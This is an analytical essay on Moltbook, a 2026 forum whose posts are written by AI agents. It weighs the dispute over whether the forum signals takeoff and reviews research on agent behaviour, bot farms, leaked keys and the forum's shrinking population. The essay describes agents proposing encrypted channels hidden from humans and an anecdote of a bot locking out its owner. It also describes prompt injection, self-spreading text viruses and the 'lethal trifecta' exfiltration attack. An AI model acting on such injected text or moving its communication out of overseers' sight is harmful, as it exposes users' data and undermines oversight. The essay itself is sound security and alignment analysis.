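# Is a fast-growing population of AI agents an early stage of takeoff? The dispute over current point and current slope

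## How the dispute began and what each side claims

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents, rather than people, write the posts. It opened in late January 2026, and within days well over a hundred thousand agents had accounts. They discussed their own consciousness, traded software advice, promoted cryptocurrencies and founded a religion about crustaceans. Researchers, investors and journalists disagreed almost immediately about what it meant. Some thought the site was an early stage of takeoff, a period in which AI drives its own improvement and ends up far beyond human ability. Others thought it was spam that made a good story. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and had led AI work at Tesla, introduced the terms used in the dispute when he wrote that some people look at the current point and others at the current slope.

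### Agents, OpenClaw and Moltbook

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory to act towards a goal, whereas a chatbot answers a prompt and stops. A program sends the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, and the model returns text. If the text contains a command (open this web page, run this script), the program carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) similarly defines an agent as a computer system that plans and acts on its own towards goals with whatever tools it has. Sceptics largely agree about the mechanics but describe them in flatter words. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter hostile to AI marketing, describes agents as engineering pipelines in which a model's output can launch other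 programs.

OpenClaw is open-source software for running such an agent at home. Peter Steinberger wrote it and first called it Clawdbot, but dropped the name after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to the resemblance. It was then briefly called Moltbot, which gave the forum its name. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, where it can read and change files directly, and it connects to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, according to the Associated Press article *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026). The agent's operator, the person who sets it up and pays for its computing, typically gives it a few personality traits and then tells it to join Moltbook.

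The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the forum. He says he wanted his agent to do something more interesting than answer email, so he and the agent coded a site where bots could spend their spare time together. The site copies Reddit's format. Agents post, comment and vote, and people may watch.

A language model works from a context window, the text in front of it at a given moment. When an agent reads a thread, the thread enters that window, so one agent's output becomes part of another's input. This makes the forum an agent network, meaning many agents that can read and respond to one another through a shared channel. Reading posts, even ten thousand of them, does not change the model an agent runs on.

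In *Into the mist*, an essay in his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark listed the subjects of the big posts on Moltbook on Sunday 1 February: whether agents should treat Claude as a god, how it feels to change identity when an operator swaps one model for another, security holes in OpenClaw, what the ten most popular posts had in common, and crypto scams. Other threads proposed encrypted channels that no human could read, and these frightened people most. On Monday the cloud security firm Wiz reported that Moltbook's database was exposed, so an outsider could pose as any agent or edit any post. By Thursday the site's own counter showed more than 1.6 million agents, which is much too high.

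### Karpathy's two posts

Karpathy first posted about Moltbook on X, calling what was happening there "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". He added that people's agents were organising themselves on a Reddit-like site and even discussing how to speak privately. The screenshots he was sharing turned out to be fake, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Read literally, "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" means that Moltbook resembled a fictional takeoff, not that a takeoff had begun. Many readers took him to be making a stronger claim, and he soon had to respond to an accusation of hype.

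His reply was longer, and it holds three separate claims that are easy to run together.

He began by conceding nearly all the criticism of the site. He called it "a dumpster fire" of spam, scams, slop, crypto promotion and prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to hijack any agent that reads it. He acknowledged that people had prompted or faked many of the posts to attract attention and advertising money, and that this was not the first time anyone had put language models in a loop to talk to each other. He told readers not to run the software on their own computers, and wrote that he had been scared even when running his in an isolated environment.

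He then attributed the range of reactions, from boredom to "it's so over", to a distinction from a tweet of a few days earlier, between people who look at the current point and people who look at the current slope. The first group judges agent networks by what they can do and are doing now, and the second by how fast the number and ability of agents are changing.

Last came a claim about large agent networks in general. Nobody had ever wired together this many agents (150,000 when he wrote) through one persistent, global scratchpad, each with its own data, tools and instructions, and the numbers might run into the millions. As agents become more able and more numerous, he argued, the second-order effects of such networks become very hard to anticipate. He did not claim that a coordinated "skynet", the hostile machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films, was on its way, though he allowed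 that the scene fitted the opening of a lot of takeoff fiction, "the toddler version". The one thing he was certain of was a computer security nightmare at scale. Beyond that he listed effects that might appear:

- viruses made of text, which spread from agent to agent (a post that gets its readers to repost it would be the simplest kind);
- "gain of function" on jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a piece of text that gets a model past its trained refusals, and the borrowed term from virology suggests that jailbreaks would grow stronger as they circulate;
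- strange attractor states, meaning topics or manners into which conversations between models settle wherever they start. Two copies of Claude left to chat freely tend to drift towards cosmic bliss, a case that people already knew about;
- highly correlated activity, like that of a botnet. Many of the agents ran on the same model, so the same input could set off the same behaviour in thousands of them at once;
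- delusions and psychosis, in agents and in humans.

None of this requires an agent that is smarter than a person or has plans of its own. A text virus can spread if the agents that read it follow instructions too readily. Most of the list falls under epidemiology and computer security, and someone who thinks takeoff is nonsense could accept every item on it.

There is also some tension between the diagnosis and the forecast. Looking at the slope means extrapolating from past growth to further growth, but if second-order effects are hard to anticipate, extrapolation won't show what people most want to know. Both can be true, since someone can be confident that there will be more agents and have no idea what they will do together. In that case, the slope is a reason to watch closely, but it does not by itself support a prediction of takeoff, and Karpathy didn't make one.

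The press mostly reported the reply as a retreat. Huamani wrote that he "backtracked his enthusiasm" and called the site a dumpster fire. Futurism listed him among the hype men who had begun to walk back their remarks, and noted his admission that he might have been "overhyping" the platform. These accounts are about half right. His first post praised what was happening on the site at that moment, and his second withdrew most of the praise. But in the second post he conceded that the site was a "dumpster fire" before making another argument. He closed by writing that maybe he was overhyping what people saw today, but he was "pretty sure" he was not overhyping large networks of autonomous agents in principle. He gave ground on the current point but kept his view of the current slope, which accounts that quote only the concession leave out.

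### Takeoff and loss of control

"Takeoff" is used loosely, but in this dispute it means a period in which AI speeds up its own progress until it far exceeds human ability. This is usually expected to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps optimising its own code and training. Fortune (2026) describes the extreme version, which researchers call a "hard takeoff" or an "intelligence explosion", as one where a system rapidly improves its own performance until it surpasses human thinking and escapes human control. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a milder version, in which researchers use AI to build better AI and people stay involved. He speculated about doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, and Fortune (2025) placed him in the slow, or at least slowish, camp.

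Every version requires that the AI cause the faster progress. Growth with another cause, such as people installing new software out of curiosity, doesn't count, however steep it is.

Loss of control is distinct from takeoff. The Hindustan Times, summarising the work of the UN's scientific panel, describes it as the practical threshold at which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In its July 2026 report, the panel warns that the risk of losing control of one or more agents grows significantly as systems receive greater agency. The report connects this risk to takeoff in only one place, where it says that AI companies increasingly use AI to write their code, that some forecasters expect this loop to accelerate progress, and that systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control.

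Loss of control and takeoff can each happen without the other. People could lose control of ordinary agents that copy themselves, or that nobody is watching, while AI research continues at its old pace. A takeoff might, in principle, stay under control throughout. Much of the alarm about Moltbook was about loss of control (the encrypted channels, the talk of overthrowing humans), but people expressed it in the language of takeoff.

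### The positions

Elon Musk made the strongest claim, saying that Moltbook's launch ushered in the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI could surpass human intelligence. The press accounts don't include an argument for this. The economist Alex Tabarrok came closer to giving one, saying that the emerging superintelligence is a network rather than the single machine most people had predicted. He reasoned that human intelligence exploded over the last few centuries because people became smarter as a network, while individuals hardly changed, and that machines are now doing the same thing much faster. The idea is serious, but it depends heavily on the agents exchanging things of value, since the human network grew smarter through trade, science and print, and a forum where everyone talks at once is a poor substitute for those.

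Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treated Moltbook as a preview, calling it a "wright brothers demo". The Wrights' first aeroplane was useless as transport but showed that powered flight was possible. Earlier demonstrations of agents working together had involved tens of agents, perhaps hundreds, whereas Moltbook had tens of thousands in the messy conditions of the real internet. Clark then asked what would happen once people added the missing parts. Agents might get a currency to trade in, or post paid tasks for humans. Somebody might turn the site's useful threads into a training environment for the next generation of models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might become good enough to power such agents, and then no company could switch them off by closing an account. Because these questions all concern things that did not yet exist there on 1 February, Clark's position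 is honest but also rather hard to refute.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view, though the site impressed him less. He found most of the posts boring, clichéd and not very surprising to anyone who had followed earlier experiments with models talking to each other. He still welcomed the episode because it would teach everyone something about how such networks fail while it was happening in public, mostly in English, and while almost all the damage would fall on people who had taken a reckless risk with their own computers.

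Others saw Moltbook as theatre. *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, by Freddie deBoer, quotes the writer Sam Kriss as saying that Moltbook is exactly what you'd get if you told a language model to write a post about being a language model on a forum for language models. Dhruv Batra gives the best-informed version of this view in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, Kahn's (2026) article for Fortune. In 2017 Batra and other researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. Nothing in the training rewarded plain English, and the bots drifted into a shorthand in which "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three and you have everything else". The researchers adjusted the set-up because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, but newspapers reported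 that Facebook had shut the bots down in fright. Batra told Kahn that Moltbook felt like the same movie again, with people reading intention into things that have a perfectly reasonable mechanical explanation.

Kahn adds that the two cases have different explanations. The 2017 shorthand came out of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and it helped the bots bargain. The Moltbook agents ran on finished models that were learning nothing from the site. A bot on a forum for bots is likely to ask for a private channel because its training data included a lot of science fiction, many Reddit users asking to move to private messages, and the press coverage of Batra's 2017 experiment.

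The theatre position is a convincing account of what the agents wrote, and it is strong on the current point. But it mostly doesn't address the current slope, and it weakens the slope reading less than its supporters suppose. OpenClaw agents act on real computers, and Kahn grants that the difference between imitating a plot and plotting may become somewhat moot. He also warns that future agents trained with much more reinforcement learning and working together might well develop private languages that people struggle to decipher. The argument about finished models applies only to the models of that week. If someone trained new ones on the site's threads, as Clark imagined, the network would start to shape later models.

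Batra also illustrates the last position, that there is a security problem but no takeoff. He builds agents for a living and said there was no way he would put OpenClaw on a device with anything sensitive on it. The programmer Simon Willison had already given the name "lethal trifecta" to the underlying fault, which is that an agent can reach private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. An attacker who controls the text can tell the agent to send the data, and Moltbook's purpose was for agents to read text from strangers. The attack doesn't depend on the agent being clever or on any trend. Karpathy and Batra both used the words "security nightmare", so worrying about security doesn't show which side of the takeoff dispute someone is on.

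### What a slope can show

The current-slope reading doesn't commit its holders to a takeoff soon, as Karpathy's view shows. In October 2025, about three months before Moltbook, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the industry was over-predicting and that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human. He said agents couldn't yet replace an employee or an intern because they lacked continual learning, handled computers badly and were "cognitively lacking", and that fixing these problems would take about ten years. He considered this optimistic, writing afterwards on X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI" (Fortune, 2025).

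When asked whether AGI would set off an intelligence explosion, Karpathy said that one had been under way for decades and was "business as usual". Compilers, search engines and coding assistants had each helped engineers build the next round of tools, and he expected economic growth to stay at roughly 2% with AI. Patel disagreed, arguing that a machine that fully replaces a worker is labour rather than another tool. Yet Karpathy did expect a gradual loss of control and understanding. He told Patel that if he wrote science fiction about it, the story would feature many competing entities that grow steadily more autonomous, with some going rogue and others fighting them off. That is fairly close to what he thought he saw in January, and it involves no takeoff in the sense of a sudden acceleration. He may have changed his mind in between, but neither Moltbook post gives a timeline.

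Both readings can be true as descriptions, since the forum was a mess and agents were multiplying. Platformer made a similar observation at the time, that several ways of thinking about the site could hold at once. The two sides disagree about what can be concluded about the future from a forum that is disorderly but growing fast.

The current point is $A(t)$, the ability of AI systems at time $t$, and the current slope is its rate of change, $A'(t)$. Takeoff requires a positive slope that is also rising, $A''(t) > 0$. The rise has to come from feedback, in which greater ability speeds up progress, so that $A'$ depends on $A$. A forum that gains 20,000 members every day because people keep hearing about it on the news has a steep slope in membership but no acceleration and no feedback.

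That example also swaps one quantity for another, which causes most of the trouble. "Slope" could refer to the number of agents, the ability of each one, how well they coordinate, or how well people keep control of them. In Moltbook's first week, the number of accounts shot up while the models behind them stayed the same. According to statements collected in the discussion thread *I've joined Anthropic* (2026), Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on how to train such models. That is work on the slope of ability, and it would go ahead in the same way if Moltbook had never existed. Anyone who cites the slope should say which quantity they mean and, if their conclusion concerns a different one, give an argument that connects the two.

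## What the agents on Moltbook were actually doing

The case for the current-point reading is that the alarming behaviour on Moltbook was imitation, human prompting or noise. Several research groups have since collected the site's posts, more than a million in the larger collections, and their findings mostly support that case. But the evidence for imitation and noise is much stronger than the evidence for human prompting, and the main study of prompting has faults that change the conclusions it supports.

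### How an agent came to post

Most of what happened on Moltbook follows from a routine described in *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026). OpenClaw has a scheduler, the heartbeat, which wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default and gives it a checklist. Installing the Moltbook add-on adds an item telling the agent to fetch a file from Moltbook's server and follow the instructions in it. The agent looks at the feed, may comment or post, and then stops. The site's files also contain encouragement ("be the friend who shows up") and suggested topics, such as something the agent has helped "your human" with.

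What a post says could therefore come from the operator, the site's files, or the model. The operator can order a post directly or write a personality that makes it likely. The model fills in whatever the instructions leave open with the sort of thing its training text contains. Only the part that comes from the model shows what agents tend to do when nobody steers them.

The site's files strongly affected what agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the files and found six changes in 40 days. Agents changed their behaviour at once when the site imposed a hard limit, such as a cap on posting, but advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became a step in the checklist.

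### The viral episodes

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) looked for the origins of six famous themes. For each, Li found the earliest post that contained certain keywords, checked whether its author posted at regular intervals, and compared how common the theme was before and after the site went offline on 31 January because of the security breach.

A person may well have started the religion, Crustafarianism, and it was never large. It began on 29 January with a post announcing that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 prophet seats remained. The post's author was active at irregular times, which Li takes as a sign that a human was prompting the agent. Li also thinks the absurd tone points to human composition, but that is a poor argument, since a language model will write mock scripture if asked. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) count the religion,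 with its five tenets and a lobster god named Lorb, among the institutions that agents developed spontaneously, but they don't test who wrote the founding post. They found 153 posts and 51 subscribers in its community, on a site that had 137,485 posts by then.

It is harder to tell whether humans prompted the calls for private channels. Li's nearest theme is "secret language", and the findings on it were mixed. Li couldn't classify the timing of the theme's first author, and the theme's share of posts fell only from 0.75% to 0.48% after the outage, the smallest drop of the six themes. The keywords include "AI-to-AI", which would also match many posts that have nothing to do with secrecy. Some of the wider alarm came from fakes. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, found that several of the most viral screenshots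 were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. Kahn's explanation, that the training data contains science fiction and Reddit threads, is enough to account for the genuine requests without a human prompter.

Hostility towards humans was rare. A keyword search by Zhang and colleagues found 646 anti-human posts (0.47%) and 13,644 pro-human ones (9.92%). Hostility looked common because the highest-scoring posts had titles like "NUCLEAR WAR" and "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", each with over 700,000 points in an archive of 27,269 agents. Three of the top four posts came from accounts that Li identifies as part of a bot farm. Those three accounts and a fourth wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's first collection, nearly all of them on 5 February, and when two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Another account had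 published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system, so the scores don't reliably measure what agents liked. The scores also distort a claim by Zhang and colleagues that posts containing attacks scored, on average, six times as high as others. Their figures imply that more than half the points behind the average for attack posts came from the top four posts.

In another story, a bot supposedly locked its owner out. Li's six themes don't include it, and Moltbook's records couldn't settle whether it happened, because a lockout takes place on the owner's computer and accounts. Confirming it would take logs from that computer. Without them it is only an anecdote, and good anecdotes were attracting attention that week.

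### Telling prompts from schedules

Li's timing test rests on the heartbeat. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, and one whose operator keeps stepping in should post unevenly. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean:

$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Li classifies agents by how irregularly they post, measured as the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the mean gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. An agent with gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and fourteen hours has the same mean gap but scores about 1.4. Li counts an agent as autonomous below 0.5 and as human-influenced above 1.0. Of 55,932 agents, 9,838 had the five or more posts needed for classification. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9%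 as unclear.

An agent's timing can also be uneven without human involvement. Suppose an agent wakes on schedule and posts with probability $p$ each time, depending on what it finds in the feed. The number of wakes between posts then follows a geometric distribution, for which $CV = \sqrt{1-p}$. To score below 0.5, the agent must post on more than three quarters of its wakes. An agent that posts on a quarter of its wakes scores 0.87, which puts it in the unclear group.

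The outage does more damage. Take an agent that posts every four hours like clockwork, except for the 44 hours that Li says the site was down. It has $n$ ordinary gaps and one that is eleven times as long, which gives

$$CV = \frac{10\sqrt{n}}{n+11}$$

This is above 1 for every $n$ from 2 to 76, and two weeks has room for only about 73 such gaps, so every one of these agents would count as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap left by the outage. That gap doesn't affect agents that joined after the restart, so it can't explain the whole 54.8%. Finding out how much it does explain would require rerunning the analysis.

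Ning Li validates the test mainly with the outage. The site reset every agent's credentials, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand, and in the first six hours after the restart 87.7% of authors had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. But the dates are inconsistent. Li gives the outage as running from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. A 44-hour outage would have ended on 2 February, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) counts 19,753 agents active that day. If the analysis used the later date, as the methods section indicates, its "first six hours" began a day late. Ning Li also writes elsewhere in the paper that the agents with regular timing came back first, and acknowledges that the work took under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors.

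Other researchers read timing differently. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest agents that were still active at the end of their collection, but the median gaps were under four minutes, and they concluded that the agents were automated. They pooled posts with comments, whereas Ning Li used posts alone, so both results may be right, but irregular timing isn't good evidence of a person. Zhang and colleagues infer human operators from a daily rhythm that peaks in North American and European business hours, but an agent running on a laptop also stops when its owner closes it.

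Even at face value, the headline finding that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent is weak. Ning Li could classify the first author's timing for only four of the six themes. If 15.3% of authors are autonomous, four authors picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time ($0.847^4 \approx 0.51$). A theme's decline after the outage also doesn't show whether a human or an agent started it. The phrase "my human", which Ning Li attributes to the site's own suggestions, fell nearly fourfold, more than the religion did.

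Humans certainly prompted some of the activity on Moltbook, and the evidence on the bot farm is strong, but it is unknown how much of the remaining activity humans prompted. The Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 early posts and called attribution "fundamentally ambiguous". Ning Li later tried to overturn that verdict, but it still looks right.

### Talk without much exchange

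The case for noise doesn't depend on knowing who prompted whom. Two other papers, Holtz's *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) and *MoltNet* (2026) by Feng, Huang and colleagues, measured reciprocity, the chance that an agent has ever replied to another agent that has replied to it.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Agents | Reciprocity | Depth of exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 | 19.7% | 93.5% of comments got no reply |
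| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 27,269 | 4.1% | 88.8% of comments answered the post itself |
| Ning Li | 27 January–10 February | 55,932 | 1.1% | 93.8% of comments answered the post itself |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | 148,335 | 2.9% | 0.5% of conversations reached replies to replies |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | about 120,800 | 3.3% | 85.6% of threads had no reply to any comment |

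The human reciprocity rates that these researchers cite for comparison range from 20% to 70%, depending on the platform. Holtz's number is the outlier. It comes from the first three and a half days, when about 6,000 agents formed a much denser network and any two were more likely to meet twice. Holtz also counts replies to comments, while Ning Li counts only comments on posts. If the difference is real, reciprocity fell as the site grew, which counts against the expectation that size alone would produce a society.

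The depth figures probably make threads look slightly shallower than they were. The site's interface returned deep threads incompletely, so Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 7,243 busy posts again, in full. Long exchanges were rare, but the second collection included a thread 47 levels deep, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found none deeper than 4.

Much of the text was copied. In Holtz's sample, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates made up 16.1% of the sample. Later, many posts were machine-readable orders to mint tokens under a home-made scheme called mbc-20. These orders make up 57.2% of the million posts that Feng and colleagues collected, and 96% of those from 9 February. In the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, the median time to a post's first comment was 55 seconds. A model can read and answer a post in seconds, so this speed is little evidence that commenters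 ignored what they were replying to. But their classifier found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads.

Zhang and colleagues call this the "illusion of sociality", meaning that agents talk a lot about community but show little communal behaviour. As evidence, they report that the agents who discuss consciousness most interact least, but their figures only partly fit this claim. When they sorted agents into quarters by use of identity language, the average number of partners was 18, 31, 35 and 22, from the lowest quarter to the highest. The top quarter had fewer partners than the two middle quarters, but the bottom quarter had the fewest.

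Larger samples can make the site look more human. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers eight months and about 185,000 active agents, and reports many of the statistical patterns found in human communities. Holtz found some of them too, including short chains of contact between any two agents and a few accounts producing most of the activity, but notes that these patterns also arise in non-social networks.

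### Whether agents changed one another

Agents could influence each other even when reciprocity is low, just as people learn from authors who never answer them. Li and colleagues tested for influence using 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. They turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of texts with similar meanings, and tracked how the embeddings of each agent's posts changed over time.

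Their first test concerned votes. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent and averaged the embeddings of all ten, of the three with the best scores and of the three with the worst. Then they asked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the best and away from the worst. With $d$ for distance,

$$\Delta_{top} = d(next, top) - d(current, top)$$

and $\Delta_{bot}$ is the same for the worst posts. Net progress is $\Delta_{bot} - \Delta_{top}$, which is positive if the agent starts writing more like whatever earned it votes. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the scores among the ten posts and calculated it again. The real and shuffled results almost coincided, both centred on zero.

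The second test compared the twenty posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the twenty it wrote after. The agent's writing moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day. Li and colleagues also put up 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen got comments, and only one got recommendations of real accounts or posts.

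The first test requires at least 20 posts per agent and the second at least 40, but the average agent in Feng and colleagues' data wrote seven. The results therefore describe the heaviest posters, many of which are presumably scripts. Both tests also measure only what agents wrote, so they would miss an agent that read a post and then installed a program or gave away a password.

Feng and colleagues describe the agents as more social, reporting that they respond to social rewards and enforce community norms. To measure the response to rewards, they calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one, for about 45,000 agents. The share was about 60% for agents with the most karma, the site's running total of approval, and they treat anything over half as a response to the reward. They don't describe a comparison with posts in shuffled order. If the top post fell at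 random among $n$ posts, the expected share would be $(n-1)/2n$, which is a quarter for an agent with two posts and nearly half for one with many. Some of the gap between low-karma and high-karma agents would therefore appear even if votes had no effect. The share would also exceed half if early posts drew more votes, as they might on a site whose audience peaked early. Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents strayed further from their stated persona after their top post, but they report a similar drift over time alone.

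The evidence on norms is better. Minting posts appeared in 47 of 160 communities unrelated to crypto. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing this flood in ordinary language, of which 305 were complaints, including one agent's that its feed was "90% JSON blobs". Some complaints came from communities the flood hadn't reached. Feng and colleagues don't show that the complaints stopped anyone, so they don't quite amount to enforcement, and 305 posts are few among a million. Still, these agents were describing something that was really happening around them. Hostility also seemed to spread within threads. Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts, although a provocative subject could produce both a hostile post and hostile comments.

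The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Whatever is in an agent's context window affects what it writes next, which is enough to explain complaints about spam and quarrels that continue down a thread. Li and colleagues looked for an effect that persists through an agent's next ten or twenty posts and found none. A lasting effect would require memory. Li and colleagues say Moltbook's agents had their own memory, but Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents had none that persisted between sessions.

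### What a fake leaves standing

Someone who holds the current-slope reading can accept all this and correctly reply that a faked instance doesn't refute a real tendency. If a human wrote the first secret-language post, it isn't evidence either way, and we have to look at what agents do elsewhere. In 2023 Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a simulated town. Zerhoudi and colleagues recount that the agents organised social events, formed relationships and coordinated plans that nobody had programmed. Batra's bargaining bots drifted into a shorthand without anyone faking it.

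The reply shows that agents can do such things, but not that they were doing them on Moltbook. The agents in the earlier results also had help. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that simulation designers give agents goals, memory and a social setting, while Moltbook's agents had little more than a checklist. Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers of agents and dense interaction are not enough to produce socialisation. This counts against Tabarrok's idea that intelligence was already growing through the network, and it gives only limited support to Karpathy's expectation of second-order effects. The minting wave is the closest match to the correlated activity on Karpathy's list, but Zhang and colleagues found one identical minting order posted 2,411 times under 136 names, which looks like operators running scripts.

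Yet the same evidence makes the current point a poor guide to the future, because researchers measured models following one set of instructions, which is easy to replace. If exchanges were shallow because the checklist told agents to comment and move on, a different checklist might make them deeper. Edits to the site's files had already changed how agents behaved during the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues observed.

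### The exposed database

The clearest harm came from a database left open to outsiders. Ning Li recounts that Wiz found it held about 1.5 million API keys, the passwords programs use to identify themselves, for agents operated by roughly 17,000 people. The exposure let outsiders pose as any agent, so nobody can be sure that agents wrote the posts under their names in the site's first days.

Agents also leaked secrets in their posts. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like API keys, from 101 agents, including at least one in the format that Anthropic uses. They also found 6,128 references to agents' private instructions and configuration files. These are all pattern matches, and the keys were not confirmed to work. One account produced 8,118 of the 25,376 matches of all kinds. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who covered a longer period, also found leaked keys and login tokens, and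 12,470 addresses on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Such addresses are public by design, but 3,529 of them had confirmed transaction histories, so some involved real money.

Even after the database was closed, anyone who took over Moltbook's server could give all the agents new instructions at their next heartbeat.

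## How many agents there are and whether the number is still growing

Karpathy's figure of 150,000 agents was the number of accounts. Holtz copied the site's public data at about the same time, on the morning of 31 January, and found posts or comments from 6,159 agents, roughly 4% of that number. The current-slope reading is right only if one of these numbers keeps growing, and either can grow without the other.

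Registered agents are accounts that somebody has created. Active agents are accounts that post or comment in a given period, such as a week. Running agents are processes that computers are executing at a given moment. Only running agents use computing power or do anything, but registered agents are the easiest to count, so news reports usually give that number.

### Moltbook's accounts

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Moltbook's exposed database listed 1.5 million accounts but only roughly 17,000 owners, or 88 agents per owner. Creating an account took a single request to the server, and the site didn't limit how often anyone could send one. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million agents in minutes. According to The Daily Wire, a conservative American news site, Nagli had registered about 500,000 of the accounts himself while testing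 the sign-up page, which would be a third of the total.

Wiz calculated the ratio of 88 agents per owner by dividing 1.5 million accounts by 17,000 people, so it doesn't show how many agents a typical owner had. Wiz concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots", which suggests that each person ran dozens of busy agents. But most owners may have had one or two agents, and most accounts may have been empty. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that software creates the account first, and a person claims it afterwards by email and a post on X. An account that nobody claimed would have no owner on record but would still count towards the 1.5 million. Removing Nagli's half million accounts lowers the average to 59. The database held only 4,060 private conversations between agents, which also suggests a small population.

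The number of accounts nearly doubled after that and then almost stopped growing. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a version of the site's homepage that shows more than 2.8 million agents and 1.5 million posts. That version must predate 29 March, when the site reported 2.36 million posts, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). On 1 October the site reported 2.92 million agents, an increase of about 4% in more than six months, according to *Moltbook* (2026) in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. The site listed only 214,000 of those accounts, or 7.3%, as verified and linked to a person.

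The number of communities is inflated in the same way. By the time of Holtz's copy, agents had created 4,532 communities, 98% of them on 30 January, but only 486 had received a post.

### How many agents ever posted, and how many still do

Giordano De Marzo and colleagues collected the site's posts and comments from 27 January to 6 October for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, revised in October 2026. They found 184,909 agents that had posted or commented at least once. They report this as about 12% of registered agents, but they calculate that share from the 1.5 million accounts that existed in early February. It is about 6% of the 2.92 million accounts that existed in October.

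Almost all of these agents arrived early. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* counted 175,036 by 29 March. The later count is higher by about 9,900 agents over 191 days, or 52 a day. This difference is rough because the two projects collected their data separately and neither dataset is complete, but it fits the "few tens per day" that De Marzo and colleagues report for new arrivals at the end of their data.

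The number of agents active in a week also peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than a factor of ten. De Marzo and colleagues call the early burst a launch transient, meaning growth that comes from novelty and fades once the first wave has joined. From June onwards the researchers captured only about 85% of new posts as they appeared, but that gap is too small to produce a tenfold fall.

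Signs of this had appeared by March. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, of 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had done nothing in the last two days of a 40-day collection. They describe the site as "continuously depopulating" and contrast it with Reddit, where communities keep roughly 50–60% of new users beyond the first week. The comparison understates how many agents stayed, because one that posted twice a week would often count as gone, but they were right that the site was losing agents. In February, Li and colleagues thought the site had passed from rapid expansion to a "relatively stabilized state", but with less than two weeks of data they couldn't have distinguished a plateau from the start of a long decline.

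| What is counted | Number | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 1.5 million | 31 January | Wiz |
| Human owners on record | about 17,000 | 31 January | Wiz |
| Registered accounts | 2.92 million | 1 October | Exame |
| Accounts verified and linked to a person | 214,000 | 1 October | Exame |
| Agents that ever posted or commented | 184,909 | to 6 October | De Marzo and colleagues |
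| Agents active in the busiest week | about 124,000 | launch period | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Agents active in a week at the end | under 12,400 | early October | De Marzo and colleagues |

Daily post counts understate the decline. De Marzo and colleagues still found roughly 10,000 new posts a day at the end of their data. But in Exame's sample of posts from June to September, ten accounts had written 52%, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts of the viral phase. Three accounts that Exame examined posted about every three minutes, although the site's public limit is one post every 30 minutes. Ten accounts at that pace would write 4,800 posts a day, close to half of 10,000, so the two sources agree well. A few programs posting on timers had largely replaced the many accounts that posted earlier. Meta bought Moltbook in March, but Exame found that the sharpest change came from June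 onwards and doesn't attribute it to the purchase.

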